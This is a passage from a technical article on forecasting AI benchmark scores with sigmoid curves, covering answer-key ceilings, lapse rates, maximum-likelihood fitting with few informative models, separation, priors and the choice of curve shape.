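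Estimates of the maximum can change quickly. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. If both figures translate directly into ceilings, the estimated ceiling fell from 67% to 58%, and a score of 48% went from 72% of the attainable maximum to 83%. However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier one covers only fatal errors. If some of the problems corrected later had only minor errors, a good model could have solved them anyway, and the ceiling was higher than 58%. Retesting models on the corrected problems avoids this question, and Epoch's index uses only the new score for any model that has both an old and a new one.

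Grading can also be faulty. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had mishandled a Tier 4 problem, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the five entries that had in fact solved it, all versions of GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.2. The fault affected only strong models, and each problem on the 48-problem test is worth about two percentage points.

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, not an answer key, to decide whether a model's change to a program fixes a bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. An earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved any of these 138 in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set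 of tests, for example, called a function by a name that wasn't in the task, so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks the engineers examined, which were ones o3 often failed and where broken tests are likely to be concentrated. It can't be the rate for the whole benchmark, because that would put the ceiling at 41%, and the best models were already scoring about 81%. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, which suggests a ceiling of 84%. The best score of 80.9% would then be 97% of the attainable maximum.

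Even this ceiling is doubtful, because models may solve tasks that reviewers consider hopeless. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. If models get credit for a fraction r of the faulty questions, the ceiling is 1 − e(1 − r) instead of 1 − e. If the 31 tasks are among the 82, r is 0.38 and the ceiling is 90%. The best score then falls from 97% of the attainable maximum to 90%, which on a curve with the invented slope corresponds to a factor of four in compute. And r depends on a model's training data, so the ceiling may differ between developers.

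### Slips and the lapse rate

Models also get questions wrong that they can normally answer, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Epoch AI marked 21 of 290 FrontierMath problems as incorrect for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the connection kept failing. This capped the score at 93%, which hardly matters for a model that scored 10% but would matter a great deal for one near the top. METR, which tests models on long tasks, has refitted its time-horizon curves to allow for failures on easy tasks.

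Psychologists call an error unrelated to the difficulty of the trial a lapse, and the lapse rate is 1 − A. For years many of them fixed it at zero. Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed how much this can distort a fit, using an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of 50 two-option trials. The observer's only mistake in the easiest block comes on the last trial, after a blink leads to a wrong guess. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56. The slope hardly changes, at 1.06, when the lapse rate is free to vary between 0 and 6%.

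This happens because the curve is fitted by maximum likelihood. An error contributes ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, where p is the predicted probability of a correct answer, and this term goes to minus infinity as p approaches 1. If the ceiling is 100%, a curve steep enough to fit the other blocks makes an error in the last block practically impossible. The fit can make that error more probable only by flattening the whole curve. The same flattening occurs when a benchmark has a few wrong answers in its key, the data include some strong models, and a forecaster assumes a ceiling of A = 1.

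Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 experiments with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate at zero in the fit made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow and biased the threshold, even when no trial had an expected accuracy above 80%. Adding trials left the bias unchanged but narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value. Fixing the rate at 2% or 4% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value. They recommended letting the lapse rate vary within a narrow range, which made the estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials.

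Nicolaas Prins repeated the simulations in 2012 and confirmed that assuming no lapses causes bias, but he still found systematic bias in both threshold and slope when the lapse rate was free. *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, his paper, adds that freeing the lapse rate can even make the bias worse when the trials were chosen by adaptive software not designed to estimate it. The two accounts can be reconciled. Wichmann and Hill concede that their estimates of the lapse rate were poor, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials can be detected. If an experiment has few easy trials, the data can't distinguish a low ceiling from a shallow slope.

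*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide from the Palamedes Toolbox software for fitting these curves, illustrates the problem by simulating 3,000 two-option trials at five levels of difficulty from an observer who never lapses. The highest score is 85%. After all 3,000 trials, the estimate of the lapse rate is only slightly more precise than the initial assumption. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% fit about equally well and are almost indistinguishable except above the range of the data.

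Psychologists can call the lapse rate a nuisance because they mostly want the middle of the curve. Forecasters usually care about what happens above the middle, and a forecast of where the curve reaches 90% depends directly on the lapse rate. In that example, the true curve crosses 90% at 1.39 on the experiment's scale. The best-fitting curve, with a lapse rate of 6.6%, crosses at 1.65. The curve with a lapse rate of 10% has a ceiling of 90%, so it never crosses. All three curves agree closely on where the observer reaches 75%, because that lies among the observed scores.

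One way to estimate the lapse rate is to add trials so easy that almost any error must be a lapse, as Palamedes Toolbox recommends. Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, gave each participant 16 such trials per procedure. That was enough to show that children lapse more than adults, but too few to reveal much about any one child, because a child who guesses on one trial in ten would get fewer than one of the 16 wrong on average. In their simulations, inattention still affected thresholds less when the whole curve was fitted with a free lapse rate than when either of two common shortcuts was used. The benchmark equivalent of these easy trials would be a few hundred trivial questions in the same format, which would reveal slips but not errors in the answer key for the hard questions.

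Another way is to assume that the lapse rate is the same under several conditions, so that all the data contribute to one estimate. On benchmarks, this assumption suits wrong answer keys, which are the same for every model, better than slips, which differ between models. The assumption failed for rats trained by Pisupati and colleagues, which lapsed on 17% of trials with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone, but on only 6% of trials with both. Fitting a single rate to all three conditions made the rats seem to combine sight and sound better than is theoretically possible, and so did capping the rate at 10%. The impossible result disappeared when the rates were separate and uncapped. A stronger language model may likewise slip less often than a weaker one, and fitting one ceiling to both would wrongly include that difference in the slope.

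A Bayesian prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before fitting, is a compromise between fixing the ceiling and leaving it free. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) provide software for this in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* and advise against fixing the lapse rate at zero. Choosing the width of the prior still takes judgement. Wichmann and Hill allowed lapse rates up to 6%, while Rinderknecht and colleagues allowed 10% because they designed their test for elderly and neurological patients. O'Brien, McCloy and Yeatman (2019) used their data to choose the limit in *Categorical phoneme labeling in children with dyslexia does not depend on stimulus duration*. They fitted curves to 90% of each child's answers with seven different limits on the lapse rate and checked how well each predicted the remaining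 10%. A limit of 15% predicted best, and fixing the lapse rate at zero predicted worst.

None of these limits would work for the original FrontierMath, where the ceiling was at least 40% below the top. Forecasters should take the prior from an audit of the benchmark they are using. The check O'Brien and colleagues used is also less helpful for forecasting, because the held-out answers came from the same range of difficulty as the rest. Curves with different ceilings can predict those answers equally well and still diverge at scores that no model has reached.

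### How the ceiling moves the crossing

Substituting q = (T − g)/(A − g) into the crossing formula gives

x* = m + ln((T − g)/(A − T))/b.

The ceiling appears only in the difference A − T. A small error in A hardly changes that difference when the threshold is far below the ceiling, but can halve it or reduce it to zero when the threshold is close to the ceiling. As an example, an open-ended version of the invented benchmark has g = 0, m = 26 and b = 2.

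| Ceiling A | Crosses 50% at x = | Crosses 90% at x = | Compute for 90% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 26.00 | 27.10 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 0.95 | 26.05 | 27.45 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 0.91 | 26.10 | 28.25 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| 0.89 | 26.12 | never | none |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 91% changes the compute needed to reach 50% by a quarter and the compute needed to reach 90% by a factor of 14. With a ceiling of 89%, the curve never reaches 90%.

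Few audits are precise enough to distinguish between these rows. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen questions and find five faulty, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 89% to 98%, before allowing for slips or for faulty questions that models solve anyway, so the 90% threshold might be unattainable. Checking every question would settle the error rate, as far as the reviewers are reliable. Choosing a lower threshold would make the error rate matter less.

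The table keeps m and b fixed, but a forecaster who changes the ceiling has to refit the curve, which changes both. Suppose the only informative models are at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and score 11.9% and 50%, as the curve with A = 1 predicts. Refitting with A = 0.95 lowers the midpoint to 25.95 and raises the slope to 2.05, which puts the 90% crossing at 27.36, compared with 27.45 when m and b are fixed. With A = 0.91, the crossing is at 28.06 instead of 28.25. Refitting therefore offsets only a small part of the shift. All three curves pass through both scores, so a forecaster can't use these scores to choose between the ceilings.

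## Estimating the slope and midpoint from few informative models

After setting the floor and ceiling, the forecaster still has to estimate the slope b and the midpoint m, but the invented benchmark has little more than one informative model.

### Three ways to fit the curve

The standard method is maximum likelihood. If model i sits at x_i and answers k_i of its n_i questions correctly, the log-likelihood of all the scores is

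ℓ(b, m) = Σ [k_i ln p_i + (n_i − k_i) ln(1 − p_i)], where p_i is the accuracy that the curve predicts at x_i,

apart from a constant. Software usually finds the b and m that maximise it by fitting a weighted straight line over and over:

1. Guess b and m. For each model, compute the position z_i = b(x_i − m), the expected accuracy p_i, the steepness of the curve D_i = (A − g)s(1 − s) and the weight w_i.
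2. Turn each observed score p̂_i into a working value, z_i + (p̂_i − p_i)/D_i.
3. Fit a straight line to the working values against x, with weights w_i. Its slope is the new b, and it crosses zero at the new m.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Models at the floor stay in the fit but hardly affect it. One extra correct answer from the invented model at 10^22 FLOP raises its working value by about 10, but that value has a weight of 0.0001.

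The routine can stall or diverge when few models are informative, so it helps to compute ℓ on a grid of slopes and midpoints as well. Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit three parameters at once to their reinforcement-learning runs, so they tried 71 ceilings and 100 midpoints, fitted the remaining exponent for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Least squares on raw accuracy minimises Σ(p̂_i − p_i)², which treats all scores as equally noisy. This is nearly true on the invented benchmark, where a score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points at the floor and 2.4 at the midpoint. Least squares and maximum likelihood both estimate the slope from the four models with a standard error of 1.62. They differ more on open-ended questions, where a model with an accuracy of 1.8% has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a model at 50% has one of 2.5.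 Maximum likelihood gives a squared error at the first model 14 times as much weight as one at the second, while least squares weights them equally and so doesn't use the first score's greater precision. But if models scatter around the curve for reasons other than luck with the questions, the low score is less precise than the binomial formula implies, and equal weights may be safer.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses least squares to fit all four parameters of a sigmoid. The sigmoid converts a model's loss on a task, a measure of its prediction error, into accuracy. The fit uses about 1,400 data points because it includes versions of the models saved during training, but versions of the same model are far from independent. Even with this many points, the paper warns that the fit can degenerate when the data are very noisy and the models are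 too small to do well.

The third method, an unweighted straight line through the logits of the rescaled scores, has to omit scores at or below the floor and performs worst of the three on scores just above it. On the invented benchmark, the expected logits are −8, −6, −4 and −2, and a line through them has the correct slope of 2. If the weakest model gets 105 questions right by luck instead of 100, its logit jumps from −8 to −4.1 and the slope of the line falls to 0.82. The same change would move the maximum-likelihood slope only to about 1.95.

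### Why low scores cannot separate slope from midpoint

The three curves in the table below all predict the same score for the invented model at 10^25 FLOP.

| Slope b | Midpoint m | Expected correct answers at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP | Expected accuracy at 10^26 FLOP | Compute for 80% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 102, 105, 114, 136 | 45% | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 2 (true) | 26 | 100, 101, 105, 136 | 62.5% | 3.2 × 10^26 |
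| 4 | 25.5 | 100, 100, 101, 136 | 91% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The curve in the first row began a shallow rise early, while the curve in the last row has only just begun a steep one. The largest gap between the first two rows is nine correct answers, at 10^24 FLOP, where chance alone produces a standard deviation of nearly nine. Scores that exactly matched the true curve's predictions for the four models would be only 1.9 times as probable under the true curve as under the shallow one, and only 1.2 times as probable as under the steep one. Yet the shallow curve needs about 180 times as much compute as the steep one to reach 80%.

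The model at 10^25 FLOP supplies nearly all the information, and it fixes only one quantity, b(25 − m), at about −2. Any slope fits, provided that the midpoint is 25 + 2/b. To tell the slopes apart the forecaster needs an informative score at some other x, as the formula for the standard error of the slope shows:

SE(b) = 1/√(Σ w_i(x_i − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the average of the x_i, weighted by w_i. When one model has 97% of the weight, x̄ lies almost on top of it and the sum is small. The standard error is then 1.62 against a true slope of 2. The midpoint has a standard error of 0.85, which is a factor of 7 in compute, and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.98. A fifth model at 10^26 FLOP would cut the standard error of the slope to 0.31 and that of the midpoint to 0.06.

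The same problem occurs with real models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the near-zero scores of two Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics, and the curve's prediction of a larger Qwen2.5 model's accuracy was off by 88 points.

### What the early part of a curve reveals

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, make a more general case against forecasting from the early part of an S-curve. Their curves describe growth over time, such as the total number of people a disease has infected. In the logistic case, a quantity y with ceiling L grows at the rate

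dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L).

The last factor, which they call the damping, eventually stops the growth. While y is far below L, the damping is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential with growth rate k. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k but very little information about L or the inflection point, where growth is fastest (the midpoint of a logistic curve).

Three perfect measurements would determine a logistic curve, but Sandberg and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance that the damping has the logistic form. Suppose it is min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where L is the ceiling, so that nothing slows the growth until y reaches L/2. They plot such curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and any two of them coincide exactly until the one with the lower ceiling is halfway up. No number of perfect measurements before that point could tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve to such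 data would produce a ceiling and an inflection point, but only because the forecaster had assumed the logistic form.

They also simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve to the case count repeatedly as the outbreak went on. The true inflection came at around time 20. Until then each fit placed the inflection close to the date of the forecast, so the predicted turning point kept moving back. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level in a similar way. They suggest treating both estimates as lower bounds, although the bound on the ceiling can fail if the damping sets in early. World oil production is their historical example. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak since the 1950s, while production has kept increasing. (Not all of those forecasts came from sigmoid fits.)

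Unlike epidemiologists, benchmark forecasters know roughly where the ceiling is. Near the floor, p − g is approximately (A − g)e^{b(x − m)}, so b corresponds to the growth rate k. If A is known, a good estimate of b is enough to locate the midpoint. On an open-ended version of the invented benchmark, the slope estimated from the same four models has a standard error of 0.31, which is as good as adding the fifth model to the multiple-choice version. With a 25% guessing floor, however, noise from lucky guesses makes the growth rate hard to estimate too, so the forecaster lacks even the one quantity that early data normally provide.

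Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing a logistic curve's growth rate helps to estimate its ceiling. In each of 500 repetitions, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points on the lower half of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2, so an estimate made without the data would have averaged exactly 1. The reported standard deviation also rose from 0.14 to 0.19 when the growth rate was known. If that is the spread across repetitions, a typical single estimate was no closer to the true ceiling.

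### When every model is near the ceiling

Suppose the four invented models were at 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP instead. A shallow curve with an early midpoint and a steep curve with a late one would predict similarly high scores, so the correlation between slope and midpoint changes sign. But if the questions are sound, the standard error of the slope is only 0.36.

That precision depends on knowing the ceiling. The true curve predicts 91.1% at 10^27 FLOP and 98.7% at 10^28. With a ceiling of 99% instead of 100%, the curve through those two scores has a slope of 3.2 instead of 2. Data from late in the curve mostly help estimate the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives formulas for how a logistic population curve responds to its parameters. They imply that at late times, changing the growth rate has almost no effect on the population, while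 changing the ceiling changes the population by almost the same amount. *Quantifying biological heterogeneity in nano-engineered particle–cell interaction experiments* reports difficulties when the data come only from the initial rise or only from near the limit.

The problem matters when a forecaster wants to use the slope of an old, saturated benchmark for a new one. If all models already score above 90% on the old benchmark, there is no need to forecast when they will pass 80% on it.

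### Slopes that run to infinity

If one model at 10^25 FLOP misses every question on an open-ended benchmark and another at 10^27 FLOP gets every question right, then for any midpoint between them, a steeper curve makes these scores more probable, and a vertical step would predict them with certainty. The estimated slope is therefore infinite, and the midpoint could be anywhere between the two models. Statisticians call this complete separation. Adding one model with an intermediate score fixes the midpoint but leaves the slope infinite if every smaller model still scores 0% and every larger one 100%, because the step can pass through the intermediate model. This is called quasi-complete separation. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, cite a 1984 proof that logistic regression has an infinite estimate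 exactly when the data are separated in one of these two ways.

Software can report a finite estimate when the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of American basketball teams from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the correct maximum-likelihood estimate of their strength is minus infinity. A standard program reported −19.24 with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, those figures provide no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

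Small samples make separation more likely. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), which studies drug trials that compare several doses, found complete separation in 18% of simulated samples of 49, 3.4% of samples of 98 and none of the samples of 490. But even a large sample can give infinite estimates, as *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) describes for a data set of about 5.5 million observations. Adding questions to a benchmark helps only if some model's true accuracy is far enough from 0% and 100%.

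With a guessing floor, the estimated slope can be infinite even though no model scores 0% or 100%. The invented model at 10^24 FLOP gets 100 or fewer questions right 29% of the time. When it does, no curve can pass below the floor to match its score, and the closest a curve can get is to stay flat until just before 10^25 FLOP. The estimated slope is then usually infinite, unless the two weakest models happened to score well. The standard error of 1.62 is therefore optimistic, since it assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve around 2.

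*Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) points out that when separation is complete, meaningful estimation is impossible with or without the separated observations. Dropping the models at 0% and 100% therefore does not help, and the forecaster has to bring in information from another source.

### Penalties, priors and shared slopes

*Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) describes a method published by David Firth in 1993 as probably the most widely used remedy. It adds a term to the log-likelihood:

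ℓ(b, m) + ½ ln |I|,

where |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. For a curve with an intercept and a slope, the determinant is the sum, over all pairs of models, of w_i w_j(x_i − x_j)². As the curve approaches a vertical step, at most one model keeps any weight, the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the best slope is always finite. Kosmidis and Firth prove this for ordinary logistic regression.

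An estimated slope can be finite and still be meaningless. In the example with one model at 0% and one at 100%, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a right answer and half a wrong answer to each model's results. The estimated slope is then 6.7 if the test has 400 questions and 3.7 if it has 20. The models score 0% and 100% in both cases, so the slopes differ only because of the length of the test.

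Firth's penalty also favours curves on which the available models are informative, which is a poor assumption when most of them are at the floor. If the four invented models scored exactly what the true curve predicts, the penalty would reduce the slope from 2 to about 1.2 and overstate the compute needed for 80% by a factor of about eight. Kosmidis and Firth show that the penalty pulls predicted probabilities towards one half. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, find that this bias gets worse as one outcome becomes rarer, and correct answers are rare near the floor of an open-ended test. They propose two corrections, one of which re-estimates the intercept after the penalised fit. Other penalties on the slope have risks too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a regularization mistake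 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

A prior makes the assumption explicit. Suppose the forecaster believes, from other benchmarks, that the slope is about 2, with a standard error of 0.5. The precision of an estimate is one over its squared standard error. That gives 4 for this prior and 0.38 for the four scores, so the scores supply about 9% of the combined precision. The combined estimate is reasonable if the prior belief is, but the forecaster should not present it as a measurement.

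Another option is to fit several benchmarks or model families together, with a shared slope and separate midpoints. If this fixed the slope at exactly 2, the standard error of the invented benchmark's midpoint would fall from 0.85 to 0.15, or from a factor of 7 in compute to a factor of 1.4. But if the shared slope were 1.5 and the true slope were 2, the estimated 80% crossing would be about three times too high, and the small standard error would not reflect this bias.

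Whether slopes are equal depends on what the forecaster pools. Different benchmarks probably have different slopes, because their questions vary in difficulty to different degrees. Model families on the same benchmark are more likely to share a slope, because a family that uses compute more efficiently may just reach each score earlier, which moves the curve without changing its slope. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Jones's 2021 study of board games, in which the curve of performance against compute shifted but kept its shape as the board grew. This is some evidence that variants of one task share a slope, but it is little evidence about benchmarks that test different skills.

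Some forecasters use other developers' models to help estimate the whole curve. The small models trained for *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) mostly scored at the level of random guessing, so the paper adds well-trained open models to fit a sigmoid from loss to score. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that the creator of the Delphi models did the same to forecast the largest model's accuracy. This method assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, even if different developers trained them on different data.

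### Leaving models out

Models at the floor add so little information that a forecaster might drop them. The safe way is to drop every model below some value of x, whatever it scored, so that luck with the questions doesn't affect which models stay in. Leaving out the invented models at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP raises the standard error of the slope only from 1.62 to 1.69, and the fit no longer depends on whether those two models guess correctly exactly 25% of the time.

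Dropping models by their observed score is riskier. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) keep only training runs that score at least five points above chance, because they noticed that lower scores tend to be noisier and disturb the fit. On the invented benchmark, this rule requires 120 correct answers. The model at 10^24 FLOP reaches 120 about 6% of the time, and its average score in those cases is about 123 instead of its usual 105. A curve through this higher score and the expected score at 10^25 FLOP has a slope of 0.48 and crosses 80% near 10^31 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude too high. Usually only one model passes, which is too few to fit a curve. Krajewski and colleagues had far more runs, with dozens of compute budgets, so a few lucky scores near the cutoff would have affected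 their fit much less.

A forecaster who has to select models by ability can use half of the questions to choose them and the other half to fit the curve. Luck on the first half then doesn't affect scores on the second, but a model that scored well because of an unusually good training run will still score well on both.

Researchers can also use the score to decide whether to fit a curve at all. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* fixes the floor at chance and skips the fit when a listener's overall data do not differ significantly from guessing. Skipping these fits is sensible, but a summary of only the successful fits would leave out the weakest listeners.

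Khatri and colleagues leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run, roughly one pass through the training data, out of most of their fits. The pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that period, and follows a sigmoid only afterwards. Unlike the invented floor models, which lie on the sigmoid but carry almost no information about its slope or midpoint, these early points are informative but belong to a different curve.

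For their longest run, they compare fits with different starting points. Fitting from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 64.5% and an exponent B of 1.70. Starting from zero gave the same values, and starting from 5,000 hours gave 64.5% and 1.67. The cut made no practical difference to this stable run, but they keep it because less stable training recipes often level off early or stray from the sigmoid at first. They chose 1,500 hours by trial, since a later start left too few points and an earlier one often added noise. Comparing results across several cutoffs, as they did here, is a good check, but keeping the cutoff with the most convenient forecast would bring back the selection that a cut by compute is supposed to avoid.

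## Choosing the shape of the curve

Every fit so far has used the logistic function. Other S-shaped functions also rise from 0 to 1, and switching between them can move the crossing by orders of magnitude, even when the forecaster knows the floor and ceiling exactly.

### Five shapes and their tails

The fitted curve is p(x) = g + (A − g)S(z), where z = b(x − m) as before and S is any function that climbs steadily from 0 to 1. It reaches a threshold at x* = m + S⁻¹(q)/b, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S and q is again the fraction of the climb from floor to ceiling. The table lists five common choices of S, and its last two columns show how each behaves in its tails when g = 0 and A = 1.

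| Shape | S(z) | Accuracy far below the midpoint | Shortfall from 100% far above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | about e^z | about e^(−z) |
| Probit | Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution | shrinks like e^(−z²/2) | shrinks like e^(−z²/2) |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e^z) | about e^z | exp(−e^z) |
| Gompertz | exp(−e^(−z)) | exp(−e^(−z)) | about e^(−z) |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(z)/π | about −1/(πz) | about 1/(πz) |

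The logistic, probit and Cauchy curves are symmetric. The probit has thinner tails than the logistic, so it stays closer to the floor and ceiling at the extremes, while the Cauchy has very fat tails and approaches both slowly. The complementary log-log curve leaves the floor as gradually as the logistic but reaches the ceiling abruptly. Rotating it by half a turn gives the Gompertz curve, which leaves the floor abruptly and approaches the ceiling gradually. The parameter m is not the halfway point on these two asymmetric curves, because S(0) is 63% for the complementary log-log and 37% for the Gompertz.

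(The complementary log-log curve also goes by the name Weibull. If x is the logarithm of a time t, it becomes 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^b) with λ = e^m, which is the Weibull distribution.)

Suppose an open-ended benchmark has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and the only two informative models score 2% at 10^24 FLOP and 10% at 10^25. Each shape has two parameters, so it can fit both scores exactly.

| Shape | Accuracy at 10^23 FLOP | Accuracy at 10^26 FLOP | Crosses 80% at x = | Compute for 80% (FLOP) |
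|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 1.1% | 97% | 25.35 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.39% | 42% | 26.65 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Logistic | 0.37% | 38% | 27.11 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Probit | 0.24% | 31% | 27.75 | 5.6 × 10^27 |
| Gompertz | 0.13% | 26% | 29.40 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

Even without the Cauchy curve, the answers differ by a factor of about 570 because the curves have different lower tails. On the Gompertz curve, going from 2% to 10% takes 0.53 units of z, and going from 10% to 80% takes another 2.33. If the first stretch requires one tenfold increase in compute, the second requires 4.4 more. On the complementary log-log curve, the same stretches take 1.65 and 2.73 units, so the second requires only 1.65 more tenfold increases.

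A lower threshold reduces the problem. The four curves other than the Cauchy cross 50% within a factor of 13 of each other.

Testing a weaker model would hardly help to choose between those four curves, because at 10^23 FLOP they all predict between 0.5 and 1.5 correct answers out of 400. Testing a model at 10^26 FLOP would help far more, since the predictions range from 26% to 42% and question-sampling noise is only about 2.4 points. But between-model scatter equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute, as in the earlier example, would move a single score by about ten points, more than the gap between the logistic curve and either of the curves next to it in the table.

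### Where the S comes from

Accuracy follows an S because questions vary in difficulty. Imagine that each question has a difficulty d on the same scale as x, and that a model solves it whenever x is at least d. The accuracy at x is then the share of questions with a difficulty of x or less, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of difficulty. A bell-shaped spread of difficulties gives an S, and a normal distribution gives exactly the probit curve. (Real models solve questions near their limit only some of the time, which stretches the curve a little.)

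The structure of the questions can suggest a shape. If a question's difficulty is the sum of many small independent influences, difficulties will be roughly normally distributed. If a model must complete many steps to succeed at a task, the hardest step sets the difficulty. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima and minima, shows that the largest of many independent values usually has a distribution close to the Gompertz curve. If any one of many routes leads to the answer, the easiest route sets the difficulty, and the distribution of difficulties is close to the complementary log-log curve. By this reasoning, a benchmark of tasks with many steps would approach its ceiling slowly, as a Gompertz curve does, and have the latest crossing in the table. This argument is only suggestive, because the steps of a real task require overlapping skills, so their difficulties are not independent.

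Question difficulties can also form clusters. Suppose half the questions centre on x = 24 and the other half on x = 28, each half with its own logistic curve of slope 4. Accuracy climbs to 49% at x = 25, stays near 50% until x = 27, and then climbs again, crossing 80% at x = 28.10. A forecaster whose models stop at x = 26 would see a plateau and might conclude that the ceiling is 50%. A forecaster who has only the scores at x = 23.5 and x = 24 (6% and 25%) and assumes a ceiling of 100% would predict that accuracy crosses 80% at x = 24.75, underestimating the compute required by a factor of over 2,000. No single S-shaped curve in the table of formulas can represent both steps.

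METR's time-horizon tasks show some of this clustering. The suite combines very short software tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, with HCAST, a collection whose shortest tasks take about a minute. Kwa and colleagues note a sharp drop in success rates between the two. GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the very short tasks and 1% of those in HCAST.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, offers another explanation for the S shape. Its 134 tasks, in fields from software engineering to formal mathematics, each give an AI agent at least 12 hours to work and improve with feedback. The scale variable is the logarithm of the time spent. *EdgeBench* models a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part helps to unlock its neighbours. The rate of progress then depends both on how much the agent has already solved and on how much remains. This gives the logistic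 growth equation of the previous section, with the logarithm of time in place of time, and its solution is a logistic curve.

Individual runs looked nothing like the curve. Many had long plateaus and sudden jumps. Only the average across tasks was smooth, and its error fell steadily as the team added tasks. The derivation also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. The team lists widely spread midpoints as one condition under which the law could fail, and tasks that form two clusters of difficulty are an extreme case of such spread.

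### Shapes that fit equally well

EdgeBench compares four S-shaped curves on its average learning curves, each with three parameters including a free ceiling. The typical error was 0.390 points on a 100-point scale for the logistic, 0.398 for the probit, 0.402 for the Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. A straight line in the logarithm of time, which has one parameter fewer, had an error of 0.717. The S-shaped curves therefore fit better than the line, but the errors of the best and worst of them differ by only 0.014 points.

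Such small errors are easier to achieve here because the curves track each agent's best score so far, which can never fall. The comparison of shapes also used each full time window, so it measured how well the curves describe the data but didn't test their predictions. The team prefers the logistic mainly for theoretical reasons, and it interprets the fitted ceiling as a limit within the range studied, not an absolute bound.

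Even a straight line can be hard to rule out. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, once on mathematics problems and once on mathematics and coding. They fitted the first 200 training steps of each run with both the logistic curve in log-compute that Khatri and colleagues used and a straight line in log-compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99, and the two were often almost indistinguishable.

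The middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight. Between 35% and 65%, it stays within half a percentage point of its tangent at the midpoint. But the tangent reaches 95% at z = 1.8, while the logistic curve reaches it at z = 2.94. With the invented benchmark's slope of 2, this difference is a factor of 3.7 in compute. Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model of reinforcement learning, in which both laws are good approximations over a limited range.

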